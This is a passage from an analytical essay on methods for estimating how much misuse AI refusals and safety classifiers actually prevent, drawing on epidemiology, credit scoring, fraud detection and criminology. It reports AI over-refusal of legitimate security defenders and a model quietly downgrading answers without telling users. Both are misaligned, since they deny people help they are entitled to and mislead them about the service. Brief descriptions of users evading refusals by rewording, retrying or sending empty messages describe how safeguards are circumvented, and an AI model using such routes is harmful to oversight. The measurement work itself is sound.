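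Linking accounts is harder because an account may not correspond to one person. One account that Anthropic investigated belonged to a reseller who used it to serve more than a dozen unrelated customers. The company also says that Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, used a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers as training data, and quickly moved to a second pool when Anthropic banned them. Some of the accounts also carried requests from two other Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so an analyst who linked accounts by their shared network would have counted three organisations as one. Stolen access keys cause another error because the thief's requests appear under a legitimate customer's name. One political hacker ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys.

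The linking rule can change the attempt block rate considerably. In an invented log, a strict rule gives 450 attempts, of which 90 succeeded, so the block rate is 80%. A looser rule merges 150 of the failed attempts into others, which leaves 300 attempts with the same 90 successes and lowers the rate to 70%. The analyst should report both rates unless there is a good reason to trust one rule over the other.

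### Why most blocks are not attacks

In a hypothetical example, a provider receives 10 million requests in one day, and 1,000 of them are malicious. Its classifier blocks 90% of the malicious requests and 0.5% of the other 9,999,000. It therefore blocks 900 malicious requests and 49,995 harmless ones, so under 2% of the 50,895 blocked requests are malicious. If the provider claimed to have stopped 50,000 attacks, it would be overstating the number more than fiftyfold.

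Now suppose the provider retrains the classifier. It makes 85% fewer errors on harmless requests and still catches 90% of the malicious ones.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Malicious requests blocked | 900 | 900 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 49,995 | 7,499 |
| Total blocks | 50,895 | 8,399 |
| Malicious share of blocks | 1.8% | 10.7% |

Total blocks fall by about 83% with no change in misuse, and would still fall by 82% if the number of malicious requests doubled.

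The August 2026 update to Claude Fable 5's biology classifier, which cut fallbacks by about 85% in tests, was one such change. Not all of the remaining fallbacks are attacks. Fable 5 still hands over requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, which scientists need for drug development, and Anthropic expects the classifier to keep blocking some very low-risk requests.

Anthropic gives no count of malicious requests before or after the classifier change. A monthly plot of Fable 5's fallbacks would probably show a steep drop in August, but attributing that drop to less misuse would be a mistake. The provider could make the months comparable by running both versions of the classifier on the same random sample of requests.

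Error rates also differ greatly between groups of users. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) reports on 2,390 real interactions from a US competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests came from defenders, yet 12.2% were refused outright. The rate was 43.8% for system hardening (making a system harder to break into) and 34.3% for malware analysis, but zero for reading logs. Requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload" were 2.72 times as likely to be refused.

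Students under attack may write more alarming requests than most security staff do, so 12.2% isn't a general rate. OpenAI does warn, though, that while it calibrates its safeguards, they may affect security professionals. Suppose a system receives 10,000 security requests, 500 of them malicious. If it refuses 90% of the malicious requests and 12.2% of the legitimate ones, it refuses 450 malicious requests and 1,159 legitimate ones. Malicious requests make up only 28% of these refusals, even though they are 500 times as common as in the earlier example.

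Retrying after a refusal isn't good evidence of malice either. Some of the defenders had told the model they had permission to do the work. When Campbell's team rewrote refused requests without those statements, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. An honest defender therefore has good reason to reword a request and try again, and in the logs this looks much like an attacker's retry.

### Reviewing a sample of blocks

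The most direct way to remove false refusals from the count is to have people read a random sample of the blocks. On the invented day, reviewers read 2,000 of the 50,895 blocks and judge 35 malicious, or 1.75%. Applied to all the blocks, that rate gives about 890 malicious ones, with a 95% interval of roughly 640 to 1,230. The sample has to be random because reviewers who start with the highest classifier scores will find a larger malicious share and overestimate the total.

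Reviewers also make mistakes, and when malicious blocks are rare, even a low error rate greatly distorts the count. If reviewers wrongly judge 1% of the harmless blocks to be malicious, they will add about 20 cases to the 35.

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they use an imperfect medical test to estimate how common a disease is. They correct for it with a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978. Let s be the share of truly malicious items that a test identifies, and f the share of harmless items that it wrongly identifies. The observed share is then a mixture of correct and false identifications:

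observed share = s × true share + f × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives the Rogan-Gladen formula:

true share = (observed share − f) ÷ (s − f)

Suppose the reviewers identify every malicious block but also make the 1% error, so they mark 55 of the 2,000 blocks as malicious. The observed share is 2.75%, and the formula gives (0.0275 − 0.01) ÷ (1 − 0.01), or about 1.8%, the correct share. The provider can estimate s and f by having a more expert panel re-review some of the blocks with more information about each account.

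It is tempting to skip the reviewers and apply the formula to the classifier itself. The classifier blocked 0.50895% of all requests, with s = 90% and f = 0.5%. The formula gives a true share of 0.01%, or exactly 1,000 malicious requests. But this works only if the provider knows f almost perfectly:

| Assumed share of harmless requests blocked (f) | Estimated malicious requests |
|---|---|
| 0.49% | 2,117 |
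| 0.50% | 1,000 |
| 0.51% | −117 |

An error of 0.01 percentage points either doubles the estimate or makes it negative. To get within about 200 of the right answer, the provider would need to test the classifier on roughly 60 million requests it already knew were harmless, which is six days of traffic. Reviewers' errors distort the formula's result much less because malicious requests make up nearly 2% of blocked requests but only 0.01% of all traffic. The formula could also work on the classifier's results for a narrow group of users in which misuse is fairly common.

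### Looking for misses in unflagged traffic

Reviewing blocked requests can't reveal the 100 malicious requests that got through on the invented day. The provider can estimate how many got through by planting test attempts or by having reviewers read a random sample of the requests that nothing flagged. Facebook and YouTube similarly use random samples to estimate how often people see posts or videos that break their rules, whether or not anyone reported them.

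Misuse of AI models may be much rarer than rule-breaking posts, which makes simple random sampling inefficient. In the example, about one in every 99,500 unflagged requests is misuse that was missed. If reviewers read 10,000 unflagged requests, they have about a 90% chance of finding no misuse. That result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 in 10,000, or nearly 3,000 misses across all the unflagged requests. The classifier's catch rate could then be anywhere from 23% to 100%.

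Classifier scores can make the search more efficient. Suppose the highest-scoring 1% of unflagged requests, about 100,000 requests, contains 80 of the 100 misses. If reviewers read a random 10,000 of these, they should find about eight malicious requests. Each represents ten, so the estimate is 80, with a 95% interval of roughly 35 to 160. Reviewers still have to sample the low-scoring requests, because those contain the misuse that the classifier is worst at recognising.

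A slower and more capable classifier can also search old traffic and pick out requests for people to read. Anthropic planned to do this for its strongest biology safeguards. In May 2025 it described such offline monitoring as a possible way to measure how often people find ways around them. By February 2026 it had "de-emphasized" the work because the results were not actionable enough to make it a priority. That may be sensible for a team trying to fix safeguards, but it removes one of the few ways to estimate how much the safeguards miss.

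Anthropic ran a large scan of this kind in 2026, after a failure. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's biological weapons classifiers had not run for eleven months on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. The same fault had switched off the logging that would have sent suspicious conversations for review. Anthropic then used Claude Sonnet 5 to read every message people had sent in about 133 million exchanges. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from people deliberately testing the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, plus a random 30 of the tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

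The company's own staff and testers produced 95% of the flags, which shows how poorly a count of flags can measure misuse. The result is also fairly good evidence against widespread misuse by the contractors, although it depends on Sonnet 5 recognising harmful requests. The Next Web doesn't mention any check of the unflagged conversations, and only such a check could show how many harmful ones the model missed.

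A provider can also select traffic by who sent it. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions and found about 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could have had military uses. A research effort is close to an attempt as a unit of counting, and it could be counted without triggering a block. This matters because, in two other cases in the report, researchers worked on toxins with Claude and the biology classifier hardly interfered, because Anthropic had designed it to keep novices from making known biological weapons and this was novel work by scientists.

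The 35 efforts are not a random sample, so an analyst can't scale them up to all users. The search would also have missed institutions that hid who they were. Whether the toxin projects count as misses depends on whether "harmful" means what the classifier should block or everything that might help a weapons programme. The provider needs to define "harmful" in writing before the review begins, because otherwise it could improve its catch rate by narrowing the definition.

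Some misuse can't be detected from a single exchange. A China-based company used Claude to run thousands of fake dating-app users, who sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. Anthropic says the company's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play service and that individual exchanges did not reveal the deception. A reviewer who read one message at a time would probably have judged nearly all of them harmless. Reviewers should therefore sample accounts, or groups of linked accounts, and read each one's activity as a whole.

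### What providers publish

Providers publish far more about bans than about refusals. Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub, a web page of enforcement figures, that it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of the year. The figures for earlier periods come from the January 2026, August 2025 and February 2025 editions of the page.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
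|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Bans rose nearly eightfold in the first half of 2026, but the page doesn't break them down by reason. Accounts can be banned for harmful requests, other breaches of the terms of service, or using Claude in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The 2025 editions mention only the usage policy, so the count may now include more kinds of bans. Networks of fake accounts could also explain much of the rise, since one company used nearly 5,000 such accounts. The total of 11.4 million bans is certainly not a count of people who tried to misuse Claude.

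Appeals don't give a reliable error rate. The 42,000 bans that Anthropic overturned are 0.4% of all bans in the latest period, but 11% of those that people appealed. If 11% of all bans were mistakes, Anthropic would have wrongly banned 1.2 million accounts. The true number is probably between 42,000 and 1.2 million, since an innocent customer is more likely to appeal than someone with thousands of disposable accounts.

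The Transparency Hub has no count of refusals or blocked requests. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only the parts of the Claude.ai service that fall under that law, and it treats the training that makes Claude avoid harmful content as a design feature, separate from the content moderation it covers. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, Anthropic said when it launched Fable 5 that fallbacks for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry happened in under 5% of sessions. This figure can't be converted into either kind of block rate, because a session can contain many requests and one attempt can run over many sessions. It also doesn't separate malicious users from everyone else.

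OpenAI's case reports have similar gaps. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that the company banned. It says the models refused to write personal attacks on a Chinese dissident, but doesn't give the number of accounts, requests or refusals.

Customers can now count some refusals. In June 2026, Anthropic agreed to tell users when it rejects or downgrades a request about developing advanced AI models (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). Fable 5 had been answering these requests less helpfully without telling users. Willison, a software developer, quotes the company's announcement that business software connected to the model would also receive a reason for each refusal. A hospital or security firm that sends only legitimate requests could use these notices to calculate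 its false refusal rate.

Outsiders would need the provider's cooperation to learn much about malicious users. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes a small precedent, a pilot with research groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. For refusals, the most useful figures would be the number of blocks in each period, the malicious share in a random sample of them, the number of attempts counted after linking accounts, and the share of those attempts in which the person eventually got help. The provider should also give the date of every major classifier change. It could publish all of this without revealing how anyone got past the safeguards.

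## Estimating what would have happened without the refusal

The earlier formula for prevented harm among the refused is n × (h₁ − h₀). A provider can get n, the number of people refused, from its logs, but not h₁, the share of them who would have done harm if the model had answered.

Lenders and payment companies have had the same problem for decades. A bank that turns down a loan application doesn't find out whether the applicant would have repaid, and a payment company that blocks a card payment may never learn whether it was fraudulent.

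### Selective labels

Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem because the outcomes ("labels") an analyst can see depend on the decisions the analyst wants to judge. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) gives the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant skips a hearing only if the judge released that defendant.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) studied bail decisions in New York City. Judges released 73.6% of the defendants, and 15.2% of those released missed a court date. Without assumptions about the other 26.4%, the share of all defendants who would have missed court if released could be anywhere from 11% to 38%.

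The researchers learned more by comparing strict and lenient judges. Which judge hears a case depends largely on who is working that day, so both kinds see similar defendants. The stricter judges jailed 13 more of every 100 defendants than the most lenient fifth of judges did, and their defendants missed 18.7% fewer court dates. That difference is evidence of what the extra defendants they jailed would have done if released.

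Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, extended such a comparison to people whom even lenient judges detain. They plotted misconduct against release rates and extended the trend. An AI provider could do the same if it randomly assigns users to different versions of a model, as companies often do in routine tests. Here are invented results for 1,000 similar requests to each of two versions:

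| | Requests answered | Answers that led to misuse | Misuse rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter version | 600 | 12 | 2.0% |
| More lenient version | 800 | 20 | 2.5% |
| No refusals (extrapolated) | 1,000 | 30 | 3.0% |

The extrapolation implies that 10 of the 200 requests refused by the lenient version would have led to misuse. This assumes that the rate keeps rising in a straight line. If both versions refuse the most dangerous requests, the true number could be much higher. Without the straight-line assumption, the data are consistent with any number from 0 to 200. Angelova and colleagues checked their own estimates by extrapolating only as far as the most lenient judge and calculating bounds for everyone else, which gave similar results.

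Bail is also simpler than AI misuse in one respect. A defendant in jail cannot skip court, so the equivalent of h₀ is zero. A person can still do harm after a model refuses to help, so measuring the effect of a refusal requires estimating h₀ as well as h₁.

### Guessing the outcomes of rejected applicants

Lenders have long tried to fill in the missing outcomes with methods called reject inference. In re-weighting, a common version, the lender groups applicants with similar credit scores and uses the accepted ones to represent the rejected ones. If a group contains 80 accepted applicants and 20 rejected ones, each accepted applicant gets a weight of 100/80, or 1.25. If 8 of the 80 default, the lender infers that 2 of the 20 would have defaulted too.

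This works only if accepted and rejected applicants with the same score are equally likely to default. Statisticians say the outcomes are then "missing at random" given the score. The assumption fails if the lender rejected people for reasons the score leaves out, and the analyst cannot detect this from the accepted cases.

Testing reject inference requires the outcomes of people who would normally have been rejected. *Does Reject Inference Really Improve the Performance of Application Scoring Models?* (Crook and Banasik, 2002) used such data from a lender that had accepted almost everyone who applied for one product during part of 1997. The lender had also recorded whom it would usually have turned down. Crook and Banasik could therefore hide those applicants' outcomes, apply reject inference, and compare the results with what actually happened.

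Reject inference helped very little. Each model's score was the chance that it would rank a random good payer above a random bad one. A model built only from the accepted applicants scored 0.782, and one built from all applicants scored 0.784, so reject inference had almost no room to improve the score. Re-weighting lowered it to 0.777. Another method, which predicts outcomes for the rejected applicants and then treats the predictions as data, was "both useless and harmless".

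The test also showed that judging a system by the cases it lets through can be misleading. In a simulation where the lender accepted only the best-scoring fifth of applicants, the resulting model classified 89% of accepted applicants correctly, but only 70% of all applicants. About 11% of the best-scoring fifth were bad payers, compared with 55% of the worst-scoring fifth. Someone who assumed that rejected applicants resembled accepted ones would have badly underestimated the losses the lender was avoiding.

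A lender can do well without reject inference because it mainly needs to rank applicants. An analyst of refusals needs to know how often refused people would have done harm, and reject inference estimated that kind of overall rate poorly. Crook and Banasik concluded that an accurate overall rate of bad payers would be more useful than further adjustments to the model, but that their methods did not produce one.

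Better statistical methods do not remove the need for an assumption. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) examines how to assess the fairness and accuracy of algorithms when some outcomes are missing. Without restrictions on why outcomes are missing, the result is a range of possible answers. Getting a single answer requires assuming that outcomes are missing at random and that every kind of case has some chance of being observed. The second condition, known as overlap, is a serious obstacle for refusals, because if a model always refuses a certain request, there are no answered cases to learn from.

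### Letting some blocked cases through

Payment companies can learn what would have happened to blocked payments by letting a small random share go through. In an invented example, a company blocks 10,000 payments, releases 100 of them at random, and later finds that 12 were fraudulent. It can then estimate that about 12% of all the blocked payments were fraudulent, with a 95% range of roughly 6% to 18%. That is about 1,200 fraudulent payments and 8,800 legitimate ones.

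Each released payment had a 1% chance of release, so it stands for 100 blocked payments. This is an inverse-probability weight, one divided by the chance of release:

estimated frauds among blocked payments = sum of (1 ÷ chance of release) over the released frauds

In Manapat, in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk from 2018, the payments company Stripe uses this method with different chances for different payments. It releases more of the payments that its fraud model was unsure about and very few of those that look certain to be fraud. This saves money, but makes the weights essential. Suppose the company in the example had released its 100 payments like this:

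| | Blocked | Chance of release | Released | Fraudulent | Weight | Estimated frauds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | 4,000 | 1 in 50 | 80 | 4 | 50 | 200 |
| Almost certainly fraud | 6,000 | 1 in 300 | 20 | 8 | 300 | 2,400 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 100 | 12 | | 2,600 |

The 100 released payments still include 12 frauds, but the estimate is now 26% instead of 12%. It is also less precise, with a 95% range of about 13% to 39%, because it depends mostly on eight payments that each count 300 times. Manapat says Stripe's accuracy figures jumped whenever a payment with a very large weight entered or left the 90-day window.

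Using this method for AI refusals would be indefensible wherever a single answer could contribute to mass deaths. Nobody should answer 1% of requests for help with a biological weapon to find out what happens. It would also be wrong to help a random sample of fraudsters build fake bank websites, since their victims would lose money in an experiment they hadn't agreed to. A payment company can cap its losses in advance, and Manapat imagines a risk team deliberately allowing $10,000 of fraud a month. No AI provider could set a similar budget for serious injuries.

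The experiment would also be less informative than it is for payments. Cardholders dispute fraudulent charges, usually within a couple of months, so Stripe learns the outcome. An AI provider that answered a harmful request would often never find out whether the person used the answer.

Random release could weaken the safeguard. If each blocked request had a separate 1% chance of release, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting at least one request through. Manapat warns about a similar problem with fraudsters who retry a card, and recommends releasing or blocking the whole payment session. An AI provider would have to make one random choice per person, or per attempt at misuse, and apply it to every request involved.

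A mild version of this experiment might be acceptable when a provider has already decided, for other reasons, to loosen a safeguard. For example, Anthropic could have given the new biology classifier for Claude Fable 5 to a random half of accounts for a month before replacing the old one in August 2026. Those accounts would have received only answers that Anthropic was about to allow anyway. But the comparison would measure only the effect of the blocks being removed, and would reveal little about those that remained.

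A safer experiment would be to randomly refuse a few borderline requests that the provider currently answers. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that bail data are similarly one-sided, because they show what released defendants did and so what jailing them would have prevented. The extra refusals would inconvenience some legitimate users but give nobody new help with misuse. They would measure the effect of a slightly stricter policy rather than the existing one.

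### Refusals as accidental coin tosses

*RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) uses randomness already in the logs, so it doesn't require releasing anything. AI models usually generate text partly at random, so the same model may refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer it in another. If chance alone decided who got an answer, what those people did with it shows what the refused people would have done with one.

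In one set of logs, ten conversations began with the same request for an episode of a cartoon series in which one character hypnotises another. The model refused nine times and answered once. Few prompts repeat exactly, so Kireyev also matches very similar prompts. An AI system converts each prompt into 1,024 numbers, and prompts with similar numbers usually have similar meanings. Kireyev combines these numbers with a risk score from OpenAI's moderation tool and drops conversations whose score is close to zero.

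The outcome is whether the user sends another message after the model's first reply. The effect Kireyev wants is:

effect on refused conversations = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | T = 1]

E means the average, T is 1 if the model refused, Y(1) is whether the user would continue after a refusal, and Y(0) is whether the same user would continue after an answer. For a refused conversation, the logs record Y(1) but not Y(0).

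Matching discards conversations that have no close partner. Kireyev's main method, a doubly robust estimator, uses them all. It needs two predictions for each prompt, X:

- m₀(X) is the chance that the user would continue if the model answered.
- e(X) is the chance that the model would refuse.

Let p be the share of all conversations that the model refused. Each conversation then contributes:

- if refused: (Y − m₀(X)) ÷ p
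- if answered: −[e(X) ÷ (1 − e(X))] × (Y − m₀(X)) ÷ p

The estimated effect is the average of these contributions. The first line compares what refused users did with a prediction of what they would have done after an answer. The second line uses the answered conversations to correct that prediction, giving more weight to prompts that the AI usually refuses. If the AI answered a prompt that had a 90% chance of refusal, the conversation has a weight of 0.9/0.1, so it stands for nine refused ones. With enough data, the estimate is right if either the predictions of what users do after an answer or the predicted chances of refusal are right, which is why statisticians call the method doubly robust.

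In one of the nine refused cartoon conversations, the user left after the refusal. The predicted chance that this user would have continued after an answer was 29.3%. The model refused 16.32% of all conversations in this set, so this conversation contributes (0 − 0.293) ÷ 0.1632, or about −1.8, to the estimate. The user who got an answer also left, although the predicted chance of continuing was 37.1%. That conversation contributes about +2.2 because it suggests that the prediction was too high. The average across all 36,410 conversations was −0.134, so a refusal lowered the share of refused users who continued by 13.4 percentage points.

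The predictions can be rough. For this prompt, the estimated chance of refusal was only about 50% to 56%, even though the model had refused it nine times out of ten.

### What Kireyev found

Kireyev applied the method to 15 models. Four of them appeared in two sets of logs, which made 19 combinations of model and logs, and 13 of these had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of the 13, refusals significantly reduced the share of users who continued, by about 3 to 17 points. The other six showed no clear effect. These are some of the 13:

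| Model and logs | Change in users continuing (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 version | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
| GPT-4o, general traffic | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
| GPT-4o, riskier traffic | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, riskier traffic | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, riskier traffic | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 |

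The adjustment made a large difference in some cases. For the model Koala-13b, refused users were 21 percentage points less likely to continue than other users, but after adjustment the estimated effect of refusal was only 3 points. People who sent risky prompts tended to leave early whether or not the model refused, so a simple comparison would have overstated the effect of refusal.

None of these numbers measures harm. A user who stops writing may have dropped a harmful plan, opened another conversation or moved to another model. One who continues may be trying to get around the refusal. When Kireyev had an AI model classify the messages that people sent after refusals, 78% of the non-empty ones repeated the request or tried to defeat the safeguard. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, 41% of the messages after a refusal were empty. These prompted another response, which often gave the help the model had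 refused. A 17-point drop in the share of users who continue could therefore mean a large reduction in harm or none.

Most people in the logs probably did not intend misuse either. The cutoff for risky prompts was low enough to include the cartoon request, and both sets of logs came from free research services that attracted enthusiasts and testers. The logs run from 2023 to mid-2025, so they don't cover current models and their safeguards.

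### When the coin toss is not random

Kireyev must assume that nothing outside the prompt's content and risk score affects both the refusal and the user's next step. A phrase meant to defeat safeguards could break this assumption if the model reacts to it but the 1,024 numbers don't capture it. People who use such phrases may be more persistent than others.

No test can rule out a hidden factor, but an analyst can calculate how strong it would have to be to overturn the result. In six of the 13 precise cases, it would have to more than triple the odds of refusal within matched pairs. Another warning sign is an effect that depends on a few persistent users. When Kireyev paired only conversations from different users in a matched comparison for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the apparent increase in users continuing fell to 1.9 points, with an interval that included zero.

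Lack of overlap is a bigger problem for the study of serious misuse. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of its risky prompts, and for nearly half of the prompts the estimated chance of refusal was above 90%. That left so few comparable answers that Kireyev excluded the model from the main results. If a current model refuses every clear request for a biological weapon, the analyst has no random variation in refusals to study. A separate safety classifier may also remove that variation, since it can give the same prompt the same score every time. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) notes that analysts without overlap typically have to extrapolate using strong assumptions. For refusals, that would mean assuming that people who make the most dangerous requests react like those who make borderline ones.

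The method would measure harm more directly if the provider checked whether an account was later involved in confirmed misuse, rather than whether the user sent another message. This would need a lot of data because misuse is rare. If 1% of answered accounts and 0.5% of refused accounts were later involved in misuse, a simple comparison would need about 4,700 accounts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The provider would also have to investigate both groups equally, even if refusals draw its staff's attention to the refused accounts.

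### Comparing requests on either side of a threshold

If a classifier gives the same request the same score every time and blocks everything above a threshold, such as 0.50, researchers can also compare requests just below the threshold with those just above it. Requests that score 0.49 and 0.51 are probably very similar, but only those at 0.51 are blocked. A sudden change at the threshold in what users do next is therefore evidence of the block's effect. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

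*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, 2022) used this method to study automated moderation of 412 million Facebook comments. In threads of up to 20 comments, deleting a comment reduced later rule-breaking, even by other participants. Hiding a comment had small effects that could have been due to chance. The study measured further rule-breaking, so it is better evidence about behaviour than a count of users who stay, but people could still have broken the rules on another site.

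Often the threshold only changes the chance of a refusal. A model may refuse some requests that the classifier allows, and some customers may be exempt from the classifier. In an invented example, the system refuses 10% of requests just below the threshold and 90% just above it. Later misuse follows 5.0% of the requests just below and 3.4% of those just above. The analyst divides the change in misuse by the change in refusals:

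(3.4% − 5.0%) ÷ (90% − 10%) = −2 percentage points

Refusals therefore prevented later misuse in about 2% of the cases where crossing the threshold led to a refusal. With 5,000 requests on each side of the threshold, the 95% interval is about 1% to 3%.

The analyst has to assume that people cannot control which side of the threshold their requests fall on. AI users have some control, because they can reword a blocked request until it passes. The most persistent people would then be overrepresented just below the threshold, which would make refusals look more effective than they are. Signs of this would be an unusually large number of requests just below 0.50, or a jump at 0.50 in something the refusal could not have caused, such as the number of earlier warnings on the account. Using only the first request in each attempt would remove most of the problem.

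Even a sound comparison covers only borderline requests, many of them legitimate. Refusals might prevent little misuse at a score of 0.50 but a great deal at 0.99.

### Comparing outcomes before and after a change

An analyst can also compare misuse before and after a safeguard changes on a known date. Unlike the coin-toss and threshold comparisons, this one can include people who never send a request because they expect a refusal, as long as misuse is measured with data from outside the provider's logs. But the analyst must assume that misuse would have stayed the same without the change, which is rarely a safe assumption.

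A model's refusal rate can rise even when the model hasn't changed. In Kireyev's data, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo refused 8.4% of the conversations in its first month and 25.4% in March 2024. The logs came from one fixed version of the model, and Kireyev attributes the rise largely to changes in what people asked. Someone who knew only the two rates might have concluded that OpenAI had made the model much stricter.

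A comparison group can remove changes that affect everyone. Imagine that a provider loosens its biology classifier but leaves its cybersecurity classifier alone, and that investigators find these invented numbers of misuse cases:

| | Month before | Month after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 20 | 32 | +60% |
| Cybersecurity | 50 | 60 | +20% |

If biology cases would also have risen by 20% without the change, there would have been 24, so the looser classifier accounts for 8 of the 32. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. But the numbers here are too small to support a conclusion. Biology cases were 1.33 times the expected number, with a 95% interval from about 0.7 to 2.6.

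The key assumption is that, without the refusal, the two kinds of misuse would have changed at the same rate. This assumption is probably false if they were already diverging in the months before the refusal began. The analyst can also run the same calculation for dates when refusals did not change. If several of those dates produce estimated effects as large as the one for the actual date, the method is measuring ordinary fluctuations.

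Those checks can't separate the effects of two changes that happened together. Providers often introduce new safeguards along with a more capable model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, so misuse might rise because of the model's abilities even if the safeguards work well. Harms also take time to be discovered. In his fraud example, Manapat leaves out the latest 60 days of payments because cardholders haven't yet disputed all the fraudulent ones. Analysts of refusals should allow the same number of months for cases to emerge in both periods, or the later period will look safer than it was.

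## Finding out whether people give up, go elsewhere or never try

To estimate prevented harm, an analyst needs to know what refused people did next, and ideally how many others never asked because they expected a refusal. The analyst can't tell from a provider's logs or Kireyev's method whether someone who stops sending requests after a refusal has given up or moved to another company's model.

### How criminologists tell the difference

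Suppose a council fits burglar alarms in homes on some streets, and burglaries there fall. Some burglars may have given up, which is deterrence. Others may have moved to different streets, changed their methods or taken up another crime, which are all forms of displacement. Homes without alarms can also benefit, because burglars don't know exactly which streets have them. Criminologists call this diffusion of benefits.

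To separate these effects, researchers count crimes in the protected streets, in the streets nearby, and in a similar area too far away for the alarms to matter. These numbers are invented:

| | Burglaries before | Burglaries after | Expected without alarms | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Streets with alarms | 100 | 60 | 90 | −30 |
| Streets nearby | 100 | 105 | 90 | +15 |
| Distant area | 200 | 180 | | |

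Burglaries in the distant area fell by 10%, so burglaries in each of the other two areas would probably have fallen to 90 anyway. The alarms prevented 30 burglaries and displaced 15, so the net reduction was 15. If burglaries in the nearby streets had fallen to 80 instead, diffusion would have prevented another 10, and the total reduction would have been 40.

The best-known review of such studies is Guerette and Bowers (2009), *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*. It covers evaluations of situational crime prevention, which means making a crime harder or riskier in a particular setting. Guerette and Bowers made 574 observations in 102 evaluations that allowed a check for displacement or diffusion, and found displacement in 26% of the observations and diffusion in 27%. Where displacement did occur, it was usually smaller than the benefit, according to the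 Center for Problem-Oriented Policing. Some crime could have moved beyond the areas the researchers checked, but *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, a later review of 43 studies of larger areas, also found that displacement was not common.

The 26% is easy to misuse because it is a share of observations and doesn't directly measure the share of offenders who moved. Each evaluation contributed between five and six observations on average. For each observation, two reviewers recorded whether the evidence was "consistent with" displacement. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing advises treating the results only as a general guide.

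Displacement is probably more common after an AI refusal than after a burglar finds an alarm, because trying another model may take only a minute. Diffusion is also possible, since someone refused by one model may assume that the others will refuse too.

An AI version of the street comparison would count misuse of the model that refuses, misuse through every other tool, and a similar kind of misuse that the refusals don't affect. A provider can observe only part of this because it has no logs for the other tools.

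### Felons who could not buy handguns

Another approach is to follow the people who were refused. Wright, Wintemute and Rivara (1999), in *Effectiveness of denial of handgun purchase*, compared two groups of people who had tried to buy a handgun in the United States. The first group was refused because of a conviction for a felony (a serious crime). The second group had been arrested for a felony but could buy a handgun because they had no conviction that barred them.

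After adjustment for earlier weapons and violence charges, the buyers had a 21% higher risk of a later gun offence than the people who were turned down (95% interval 8% to 36%) and a 24% higher risk of a later violent offence (95% interval 11% to 39%). This means refusal was associated with a 17% lower risk of gun offences and a 19% lower risk of violent ones.

This design handles displacement well. If a refused buyer gets a gun from a friend and uses it in a robbery, the robbery still counts as an offence by a refused person. The comparison therefore estimates the gap between h₁ and h₀, the shares who do harm with and without help, even if researchers don't know where refused buyers went.

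The study's main weakness is that the groups differed from the start. People with convictions might be more likely to reoffend than people with only arrests, which would understate the benefit of refusal. But they might also spend more time in prison or under supervision, which would exaggerate it. Adjusting for earlier charges only partly corrects for these differences. Wright and colleagues concluded only that refusal "may lower" later criminal activity.

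The method applies to AI better than the 17% figure does. Its advantage is that it tracks people and counts harm they do by any means, whereas a provider usually tracks accounts and sees only what happens on its own service. Gun buyers have to identify themselves, so researchers can look them up in criminal records later, but an AI provider may have only an email address, possibly a newly created one. The 17% figure depends on how easily refused buyers can get a gun elsewhere, and refused AI users may have much easier alternatives.

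### People searching for child abuse material

Internet companies have blocked searches for child sexual abuse material for years, and researchers have studied what the searchers do next. These searches resemble AI misuse more than gun purchases do, because the person is often anonymous and can quickly try another service.

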